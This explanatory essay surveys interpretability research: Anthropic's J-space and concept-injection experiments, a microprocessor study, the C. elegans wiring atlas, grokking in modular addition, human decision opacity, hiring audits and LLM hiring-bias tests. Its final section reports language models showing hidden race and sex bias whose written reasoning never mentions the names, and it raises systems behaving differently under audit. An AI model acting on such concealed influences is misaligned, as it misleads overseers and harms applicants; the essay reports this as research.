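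They call their tool the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how much a small change in each input changes each output. Suppose that raising an activation by 0.01 raises the model's score for the word "Paris" by 0.03 in one text, 0.01 in a second and 0.02 in a third. The effects per unit are 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens averages such effects over many contexts and counts effects on what the model eventually writes. It can therefore pick up a concept that the model could express but may never mention in the current text.

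The researchers call the set of states they found this way the J-space, which lies in a band of intermediate layers. Apolo, a company that published an explainer of the work, says the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variation in the model's activations and that the rest of the processing happens outside it.

The lens selects states by their effect on words, so the model's ability to put them into words is unsurprising. The more interesting claim is that the model also uses these states for deliberate reasoning, can control them and can apply them flexibly to different tasks. According to Bownds, the J-space had all five properties the researchers expected of a global workspace.

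That term comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work, running side by side without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all these systems at once, including those for speech, memory and planning. This would explain why people can report what they are looking for but not how their eyes detect edges. It also fits experiments in which a word flashes by too briefly for people to report it, yet speeds up their response to a related word.

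The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory in which long-distance connections between neurons form the workspace. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), compares this workspace with the J-space. Anthropic invited the commentary, and the two discussed the results with Lindsey while the researchers were still revising the report, partly in response to their questions. Their comments are therefore well informed, but not an independent replication.

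Like a workspace, the J-space is a small set of states that serves both speech and reasoning, but the mechanism is different. In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, a signal that enters the workspace sets off sudden, widespread activity, which feeds back on itself and keeps the information available for a while. A language model runs through its layers once for each word, in one direction. It can keep information available only by using its earlier activations or the text it has written.

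The evidence differs too. Neuroscientists mostly compare brain activity when people report seeing something with activity when they do not, whereas the Anthropic researchers could calculate how each activation affected the model's words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method. *J-Space* concludes that the result neither demonstrates nor rules out subjective experience in Claude. Researchers dispute the theory as an account of consciousness, but they can use it to explain what people can report without settling that dispute.

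Having a state in the J-space is not enough for a model to know about that state. In Lindsey's example, a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model may answer "I am thinking about love" simply because "love" was the next word it was going to produce. Lindsey, like Singh and colleagues, would not count that as introspection. He tried to rule out this explanation by asking the model whether there was an injected thought at all, but he acknowledges that he did not show directly that the model represents its own states.

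### Where the cause acts

A.K. could report her amusement, and Desmurget's patients could report an intention to move. None of them could report that the current was the cause, though they all knew that surgeons were working on their brains. Opus 4.1 sometimes reported the interference, and the open models often noticed it but could not name the injected concept. The patients and the models may have differed because they were asked different questions. Lindsey asked whether anyone had planted a thought, whereas Fried asked A.K. what was making her laugh, which invited her to look for something funny. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment, Opus 4.1 almost never recognised the injection either.

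In both people and models, then, whether a cause can be reported depends on where it acts. The J-space may explain why Claude could mention adding 6 and 9 but not its estimate of "near 92". The estimate may lie outside the states Claude can put into words, but this is a guess that researchers would need to test. Similarly, if the postcode makes a clerk who turns down a loan think "that's a bad area", he can report that thought. If it only makes the whole file seem less sound, he can report his doubts but will have to look for a reason for them, and he may cite the collateral because it is on the page.

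## A microprocessor, a worm and a small network: what full access to the parts explains

Jack Lindsey could plant the concept of bread in Claude because he could read and change all of its activations. No surgeon has such access to a living human brain. But it is unclear how much a researcher can explain even with full access to a system's parts. Researchers have tried to find out by studying a computer chip, a worm and a very small neural network.

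### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in an Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' findings against the right answer.

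The chip works through a program one instruction at a time. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the arithmetic unit, and the chip stores the result. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, the adders of logic gates, and the gates of transistors, which act as on-off switches. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would lead towards this kind of explanation.

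An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulation of the chip gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to simulate the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

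Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest made no difference. None of the 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor", even if jamming it stops only that game. Each does a simple job, such as helping to add two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that job before its first picture appears.

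Neuroscientists also plot a neuron's tuning curve, which shows how strongly it responds to different stimuli. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five examples in their paper had no direct part in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and the transistors' activity changed between stages of the game.

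Their other analyses also found patterns that looked meaningful:

| Analysis | Result on the chip | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", like types of brain cell | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing transistors in pairs | Almost no relation between most pairs | Treating them as independent fails badly for 64 together |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms similar to brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
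| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarising all activity as six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the read-write signal | The match reveals little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording already had complete data on the chip, so more data would not have helped. Disabling a transistor showed that a game needed it, but not what the game used it for. The other analyses mostly found correlated activity, which can have many causes. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation while they damaged it, or if they had known to look for adders. Someone can use the simulation to predict the state of every transistor without knowing that the chip contains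 an adder.

### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect methods that failed on the chip to work better on a brain, although they list many differences between the two. Neurons are slower than transistors, have far more inputs and work in parallel on a far larger scale. The brain also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But other differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has a few thousand parts of one type, it behaves the same way every time, and researchers can do anything they like to it.

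A more serious difference is that the chip runs a separate program, which a brain does not. The same chip runs all three games, and the program, which Jonas and Kording did not analyse, determines which one. Learning changes a brain's connections, so damage to one part might affect a particular ability more directly than damage to a transistor does. Jonas and Kording grant that tuning curves may make more sense for brains, whose areas are more specialised, though they suspect that some of this specialisation is an illusion.

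Neural networks are like brains in this respect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. On this comparison, Jonas and Kording damaged the machine, while changing a network's weights edits the program. Their study is therefore good evidence that these methods can mislead even with complete data, but weaker evidence of how often they mislead researchers studying brains or networks.

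### A worm that its wiring diagram doesn't predict

The chip's wiring diagram was at least enough to simulate it. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but the diagram has not been enough to predict how signals travel through the worm. Part of the problem was that the original diagram had gaps, especially among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes these gaps and cautions that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

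In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested what the wiring diagram could predict. They genetically modified worms so that light would activate a neuron and active neurons would glow. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron and watched the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict criteria, activating the first neuron reliably affected the second in 1,310 pairs (6%).

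The diagram helped somewhat, since neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than neurons linked only through others. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect. The researchers also used the diagram to build a simulation that let signals travel by every possible route. Across all pairs, it predicted the size of the measured responses less accurately than guessing the average response every time. Its predictions still matched the measurements poorly after the researchers adjusted the strength of each connection to fit them.

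One reason is that neurons also communicate without wires, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. Based on the diagram, a neuron called RID should have had no effect on three other types of neuron, but all three responded strongly when the researchers activated it. In mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for this kind of release, the responses were weak or absent. The researchers found 53 other pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way. The diagram also doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how quickly it acts.

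Some of the disagreement may come from the experiment rather than the diagram. The simulation's timing assumptions could be wrong, and the modified worms crawled at only about 0.02 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. But the finding about RID doesn't depend on the simulation, because RID has only weak and indirect connections to the neurons that responded.

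Researchers who model the worm can now compare their models with these measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* activates a core set of simulated neurons one at a time to produce a comparable map. Other simulations, including the one in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, still leave out signals that travel outside the wiring.

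Wiring diagrams of larger brains have nevertheless been useful. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from it. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are needed for the fly to start feeding. This suggests that a diagram can identify the neurons involved in a behaviour even if it can't predict exactly how strongly each will respond. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, together with recordings of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Researchers can therefore compare wiring and activity in the same animal, which was not possible in the worm studies.

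### A network that adds by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had more success with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It did only modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 3 hours after 10 is 1. Their network used a 113-hour clock, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 30 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to do the rest correctly.

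They concluded that the network treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by adding rotations. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency. At frequency 14, going up by one turns the position by 14/113 of a full circle, or 44.6 degrees. The network represents each position by its cosine and sine:

| Number | Angle after removing full turns | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
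| 100 | 140.2° | −0.77 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 258.1° | −0.21 | −0.98 |
| 17 | 38.2° | 0.79 | 0.62 |

To combine the rotations, it uses two rules from school trigonometry. If *w* is the turn for each step of one, then for any numbers *a* and *b*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

For 100 and 30, the first rule gives 0.16 + 0.63 = 0.79, and the second gives −0.13 + 0.75 = 0.62. These are the cosine and sine for 17.

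The network must still choose an answer. It gives each candidate *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which it gets by multiplying the two cosines, multiplying the two sines and adding the results. For 17, this is 0.79 × 0.79 + 0.62 × 0.62 = 1, the highest possible score. But at frequency 14, the number 25 lies only 3.2 degrees away from 17 and scores almost as high. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. If all five counted equally, the totals would be:

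| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. A formula using only five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 433 of the network's 512 neurons each closely followed a pattern at a single frequency.

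A close match can mislead, as the chip shows, so the researchers also intervened on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its errors much larger. Removing everything except the five reduced its measured error by 70%, apparently because the rest was mostly noise. When the researchers replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with values from their formulas, the error rose by only 3% and the network got just as many sums right.

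Removing a frequency is like jamming a transistor, but the researchers learned much more from it because they already had a hypothesis about what the frequencies did, and because the network performed only one task, which is what Jonas and Kording had wanted for the chip. Removing a frequency was also more useful than removing a single neuron, because each frequency is spread across many neurons.

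Access to the training process also explained a delay in the network's learning. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones for thousands of rounds, until its accuracy on them suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. To someone who tested only its answers, the network would have seemed to learn to add all at once. By examining earlier versions, Nanda and colleagues found that it had memorised the training sums by about round 1,400, then gradually built the circular method until about round 9,400. Accuracy on new sums jumped only after that, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

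### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks may solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on a 59-hour clock. A network with ordinary attention, which let it adjust how much it drew on each input, seemed to use the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong's team called the Clock. Another, with fixed attention, seemed to use a different method, which they called the Pizza.

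The Pizza method finds the midpoint between two numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3, 12 and 1, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The method can't distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints are all at the centre even though their sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

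The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores when the researchers isolated a circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. So two networks could apparently learn the same task from the same examples but use different methods.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes this and argues that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a rule for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the same way, 17 and 25 are almost indistinguishable at frequency 14 but easy to tell apart at frequency 35.

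In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues analysed all the neurons of each frequency together in networks that Zhong's team had published. They found the Pizza pattern in both a supposed Pizza network and a supposed Clock network. They accept that a network could in theory use the Clock method but conclude that it doesn't arise naturally.

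The dispute is about how the network combines the two inputs. Most of Nanda and colleagues' tests can't settle it, because they examined the frequencies and the final scoring, which are similar in both methods. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circles as a robust finding across studies of modular addition. But researchers with complete access to a network that does one kind of sum still disagreed about a central step nearly three years after the first account.

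### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

Olah listed the advantages of studying artificial networks in a 2021 note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). The worm is among the easiest nervous systems to study, yet researchers have far less access to it than to even a large network whose weights they hold:

| Access | Network | Worm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every unit | Exact activations for millions of inputs | Indirect, noisy signals from neurons in the head |
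| Connections | Every weight available | Strength and direction of effect often unclear |
| Exact repetition | Same calculation each time, if the settings are fixed | Responses vary between trials |
| Interventions | As many as the researchers want, in any part | At most about 80 in a 40-minute session |
| Copies | Identical, so many teams can study the same one | Wiring varies between animals |
| Training history | Researchers can save and rerun it | Past experience alters connections and is hard to reconstruct |

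Researchers can build on each other's work more easily when they can study identical copies of a network. Olah and his colleagues all know that unit 4c:447 in a particular image-recognition network detects cars. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron can't give it to another laboratory, and will soon lose access to it too. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues were able to challenge the Clock and Pizza account by examining some of the same networks it was based on.

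Olah also describes a way to find out what a unit responds to. Researchers start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change it to make the unit more active. If a whole dog's head appears, with the eyes and ears in the right places, the unit probably responds to dogs' heads. If only an ear appears, it may just detect ears, which are common in pictures of dogs. Neuroscientists have tried similar methods, but they usually have to use an artificial network as a stand-in for the brain, so part of the resulting image may reflect that network rather than the brain.

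These advantages are large, and none of them depends on self-reports from the network. But Jonas and Kording had almost all of them with the chip. They could read every transistor, repeat any run exactly and damage any part, and they still didn't figure out how it worked. Access lets researchers test an explanation much more thoroughly, but they still have to come up with the explanation themselves.

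### When there may be no short explanation

The network trained on modular addition had a short explanation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019), the latter a co-author of the chip study, doubt that networks that do harder things have one. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand that code, but nobody can say how the trained weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

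Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out many others that would improve a player's game. They also cite work on shrinking networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers could not readily shrink these networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the smaller versions.

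Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the reason is that the world contains many facts that no general principle implies. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. A system that knows as much as a person must store a great many such facts. The argument applies to brains too, and Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists may learn more by asking how brains develop and learn than by trying to summarise the result.

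Modular addition, like noughts and crosses, is at the simple end of this scale. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that a useful description would let people build a working network without training it. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) does this for modular addition by giving formulas for the weights of a simple network that solves it. Nobody has come close to doing the same for a large language model, and the balloon argument is a good reason to think nobody will do it in a few pages.

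However, the argument is about describing a whole system, and a single decision may have a short explanation even if the system doesn't. Anthropic's attribution graphs, for instance, explain one output at a time. A loan network could contain thousands of facts about borrowers and still have refused one applicant because of her postcode. Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility that people will one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, and they have no doubt that this would be easier than understanding a human brain, though they allow that brains might be easier in some respects, for example if their parts are more separate.

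More recent disagreements are partly about whether explanations of one network will apply to others. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues warn that if small networks learn unrelated methods for the same task, a language model might contain many unrelated methods for it, leaving researchers little hope of finding common patterns. Their own results suggest that the methods are shared, but only for modular addition. Amodei is more hopeful about large models, and points out that people had thought for decades that the black box could not be opened. However, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says the field has many intriguing results but little consensus on a framework or its key concepts.

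Neuroscience has a similar problem despite its longer history. Ba's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that methods for recording from brains have improved greatly over the past decade, but that researchers still lack a theory connecting the activity of neurons to intelligent behaviour. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, some neuroscientists now judge models by how well they predict brain activity, while some machine-learning researchers have turned from prediction to explaining circuits. The microprocessor shows the risk of judging models by prediction, because its simulation predicted everything the chip did but explained very little.

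Even if the weights of a loan network have no short description, an auditor could follow Lillicrap and Kording's advice and study how the network learned. She could retrain it without the postcodes, or without one branch's loans, and see which decisions changed. Nobody can do that with a loan clerk, because nobody can remove the clerk's experience of borrowers or list most of it.

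## Judges, recruiters and hiring models tested from outside

An auditor can retrain a loan network but not a judge or a recruiter, yet people seem less troubled by not knowing how judges and recruiters decide. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, report three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. They think this is partly because people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions.

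### Why a judge seems easier to understand

People often think they know how a device works until they are asked to explain it. When they try, they find gaps and then rate their understanding lower. Bonezzi and colleagues applied this method to three decisions: a judge estimating whether a prisoner would reoffend if paroled, a recruiter assessing a video interview, and a radiologist looking for osteoarthritis in a scan. Half the participants read that an algorithm did the job instead.

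About 400 people took part in each experiment, all recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Some gave the rating straight away, and others first had to write out how the decision-maker worked, putting "GAP" wherever they didn't know.

| Decision-maker | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
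| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered the ratings for the judge by 2.13 points and those for the algorithm by 0.93, which left the two almost level. The two columns come from different people, so they don't show anyone changing their mind, but the pattern was similar in later experiments, where the same people gave ratings before and after explaining.

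Bonezzi and colleagues think people get this sense of understanding by projection. When asked how a judge assesses a prisoner, people imagine how they would do it themselves and assume the judge does much the same. They are less inclined to assume this about a program. To test the idea, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge who will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people find it very difficult. Explaining lowered the ratings for the judge by 1.38 points among those told it was easy and by 0.48 points among those told it was difficult. What participants were told did not significantly affect how far the ratings for the algorithm fell. Participants' ratings of how well they understood their own way of judging also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with their ratings for the algorithm (0.48).

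In another experiment, some participants first described how they differed from a radiologist. This lowered their initial rating of how well they understood a radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25, about the same as the rating for an algorithm. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people partly guess at the causes of their own choices, people who project their own reasoning onto a radiologist are relying partly on a guess about themselves.

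These experiments measure how well people feel they understand a decision, so they can't show that a judge is as opaque as a program, which Bonezzi and colleagues assume. Even after explaining the decision, participants rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than that of the algorithm. Some of this gap may be left over from the illusion of understanding, but some could be real knowledge, since most adults have been to a job interview. The participants also had no information about any particular judge or recruiter, whereas a defendant in court usually hears some reasons.

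In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, the science writer Emma Young (2022) suggests a different reason why people trust experts. Becoming a judge takes years and is fiercely competitive, so people may assume that judges' methods are sound without claiming to know them. She thinks an algorithm with a good enough record could earn the same trust. Both explanations could be true, since the experiments in the table are about understanding rather than trust.

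### Made-up applicants

Economists have a better way to learn how recruiters choose. They send applications from made-up people. In a paired-application audit, researchers send an employer two applications, randomly assigning a distinctively Black name to one and a distinctively white name to the other. Other differences between the applications even out over thousands of pairs, so any remaining gap in replies must come from the names.

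For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest companies in the United States. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, with four pairs of applications per job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants.

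Averages hid large differences between companies. The fifth of companies with the worst racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

Each company received so many applications that Kline and colleagues could identify 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, while expecting to have wrongly included no more than about one. At least 20% of the jobs at those companies showed discrimination. The researchers doubt that hiring software explains the differences between companies, because the racial gaps were similar whichever supplier provided the company's hiring website.

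However, an audit can't show why a particular applicant was rejected. With a gap of 2.1 percentage points, about 233 of 1,000 applications with Black names got a reply, while about 254 would have got one with white names. That is a net loss of about 21 replies because of the name, but nobody can tell which of the 767 unanswered applications would have got one with a white name. When an employer calls one applicant in a pair and ignores the other, the reason may be the name, some other random difference, or who read the applications that day.

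A hiring audit doesn't reveal motives. Kline and colleagues measured unequal treatment "however motivated". A recruiter who dislikes Black applicants and one who assumes they will be less productive would produce the same results, and US law forbids both kinds of discrimination. The researchers are unsure whether an audit would be enough to win a discrimination case, but they think regulators could use one to decide which companies to investigate.

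### Parole judges and their meal breaks

In an audit, the researchers decide which name goes on which application. Researchers working from past records can't assign the suspected cause in this way, so they have to rule out everything else that might have varied with it. A famous study of parole judges shows how hard that is.

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pessoa, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. A morning snack and lunch divided each judge's day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers speculated that making repeated decisions wears judges down, so they increasingly take the easier option of refusing.

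The researchers had good reasons to think that a prisoner's place in the queue was a matter of luck. It depended almost entirely on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers could not see how earlier cases had gone. The judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The pattern also remained when the researchers controlled for the crime, time served and previous prison terms.

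In surveys, neither the lawyers nor the parole board members were aware of any such effect. The board members may have failed to notice what influenced them, like the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings, or the effect may not exist.

Critics soon argued that the order of cases was not random. For *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed a parole judge, three lawyers and others involved in the hearings. According to Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they learned that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but Glöckner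 notes that they did not report whether it was as steep.

Glöckner also showed how a judge who ignores hunger, fatigue and the order of cases could produce the same pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. In Glöckner's example, 36 of every 100 cases deserve a favourable ruling, and the judge avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before lunch. When five minutes remain, only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. That leaves about 4 favourable cases and 29 unfavourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases she might still hear before lunch would end in a favourable ruling, although she decides every case on its merits. The longer case she puts off becomes the first one after lunch, which raises the rate of favourable rulings at that point.

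Glöckner's simulated judge produced a drop similar in size to the real one. This explanation is weaker because the judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take. He suggests she could judge by the thickness of the file or whether a lawyer is present, but admits this is a fairly strong assumption. He then simulated a judge with no foresight. The decline reappeared when he dropped the last 5% of each session's cases, as Danziger and colleagues had done to avoid small samples, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before.

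In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new data from the same parole system and found a "similar, though weaker, pattern". They tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were managing their time as he described. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, and the paper is preliminary, so the finding still lacks an independent check. Prisoners who appear late in a session plausibly do somewhat worse, but nobody has established that hunger or fatigue is the reason.

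Despite these doubts, the study has become a standard argument for using AI in court. Chatziathanasiou (2022, *Beware the Lure of Narratives*) complains that writers on the subject cite hungry judges to answer worries about biased software. The study is a poor answer to those worries, because even a large effect of meal breaks on judges would not show whether a given program is fair.

### Submitting the same file twice

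A judge who hears a case before lunch can't hear it afresh afterwards, but an auditor can submit the same file to a model twice. For example, she could test a model that decides whom to interview by submitting 100 résumés, each once with a woman's name and once with a man's, with nothing else changed.

| Model's answer | Résumés |
|---|---|
| Interview under both names | 30 |
| Interview only under the woman's name | 12 |
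| Interview only under the man's name | 4 |
| No interview under either name | 54 |

The model would interview 42% of the women and 34% of the men, a gap of 8 points. An audit of a human recruiter could reveal a similar gap, but the auditor of the model also knows which 16 résumés had a different outcome when the name changed. She should first submit some résumés twice unchanged, because language models often choose their words partly at random, and some of the answers might have differed anyway.

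She can explain the decision on each of those 16 résumés in a way that no audit of employers allows, because she knows that a different name would have changed it. She still doesn't know how the name affected the result inside the model. The name was also not the only cause, since a much stronger résumé might have succeeded under either name.

A test that changes only one feature of an application can miss discrimination that works through another. Suppose a model gives 10 points for each year of experience and 15 for attending a certain college, and invites anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant with five years' experience gets 65 points if she went to that college and 50 if she did not. Changing her name makes no difference, so the model passes a test that changes only names. But if most white applicants went to the college and few Black applicants did, the model will turn away a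 larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants with five years' experience. An auditor could change the college as well, but if the result changed, the auditor would still have to decide whether the model was using the college as a sign of quality or of race, because employers may have legitimate reasons to prefer one college to another.

She also can't test every possible file. Twenty yes-or-no entries allow more than a million combinations, and a résumé written in prose allows far more. A name may have no effect on the résumés she tests but a large effect on others.

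Finally, a system may behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. A company could build a hiring program that does something similar. Even if no one intends to deceive the auditor, a program may pass the audit and then discriminate in use because the test was unlike the real work.

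### Hiring models that passed the simple test

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a difference between simple and realistic tests of hiring bias. They gave language models real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With little other context, the models treated the groups almost equally, as earlier researchers had found.

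The researchers then made the prompts more like those of a real employer. They added either a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models showed gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompts kept the same warnings against discrimination. Adding details about Meta increased the gap between Black and white candidates from 2 points to 11 for one model, Mistral Small.

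Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Kline and colleagues had found the opposite racial gap among employers, so an auditor who assumed that models copy recruiters' bias would have expected them to favour white candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed those phrases.

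Small changes to the prompt also had effects that were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three commercial models from 2024 and 2025, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta details when they had to answer only yes or no. The gap vanished when the models had to write some reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. An auditor therefore needs the prompts a company actually uses before clearing its hiring model. These results don't suggest that the models detected that they were being tested.

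In the conditions with significant gaps, the researchers searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or sex, and had GPT-4o read it too, but found none. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, had changed its decision when the name changed. None of the reasoning mentioned the name's influence. This agrees with the experiments in which models left hints out of their chains of thought, but here the omitted influence is one that employers may not lawfully consider. Submitting each résumé twice, with different names, exposed a problem that a manager checking the model's reasons one by one would have missed.

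Removing names from the résumés would not have been enough to prevent racial bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which have mostly Black students, and others named Georgetown or Emory, mostly white universities of broadly similar standing in the same cities. Several models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

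As in the example of the college worth 15 points, this test alone can't distinguish race from other things a college might signal. To separate them, the researchers changed the models' activations. Using a separate set of made-up examples, they found the direction in which activations differed between prompts about Black people and prompts about white people. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. If the average was 4 for one group and 2 for the other, they set it to 3 for everyone. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tried. It also reduced the preference for historically Black colleges. Since the examples used to find the direction had nothing to do with colleges, the models had probably inferred race from the college.

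The change lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 3.7 percentage points. But it requires access to the model's weights, so the researchers could apply it only to the open models, not the three commercial ones. Their prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, and they compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. Newer models may behave differently, so anyone using one for hiring would have to test that model too.

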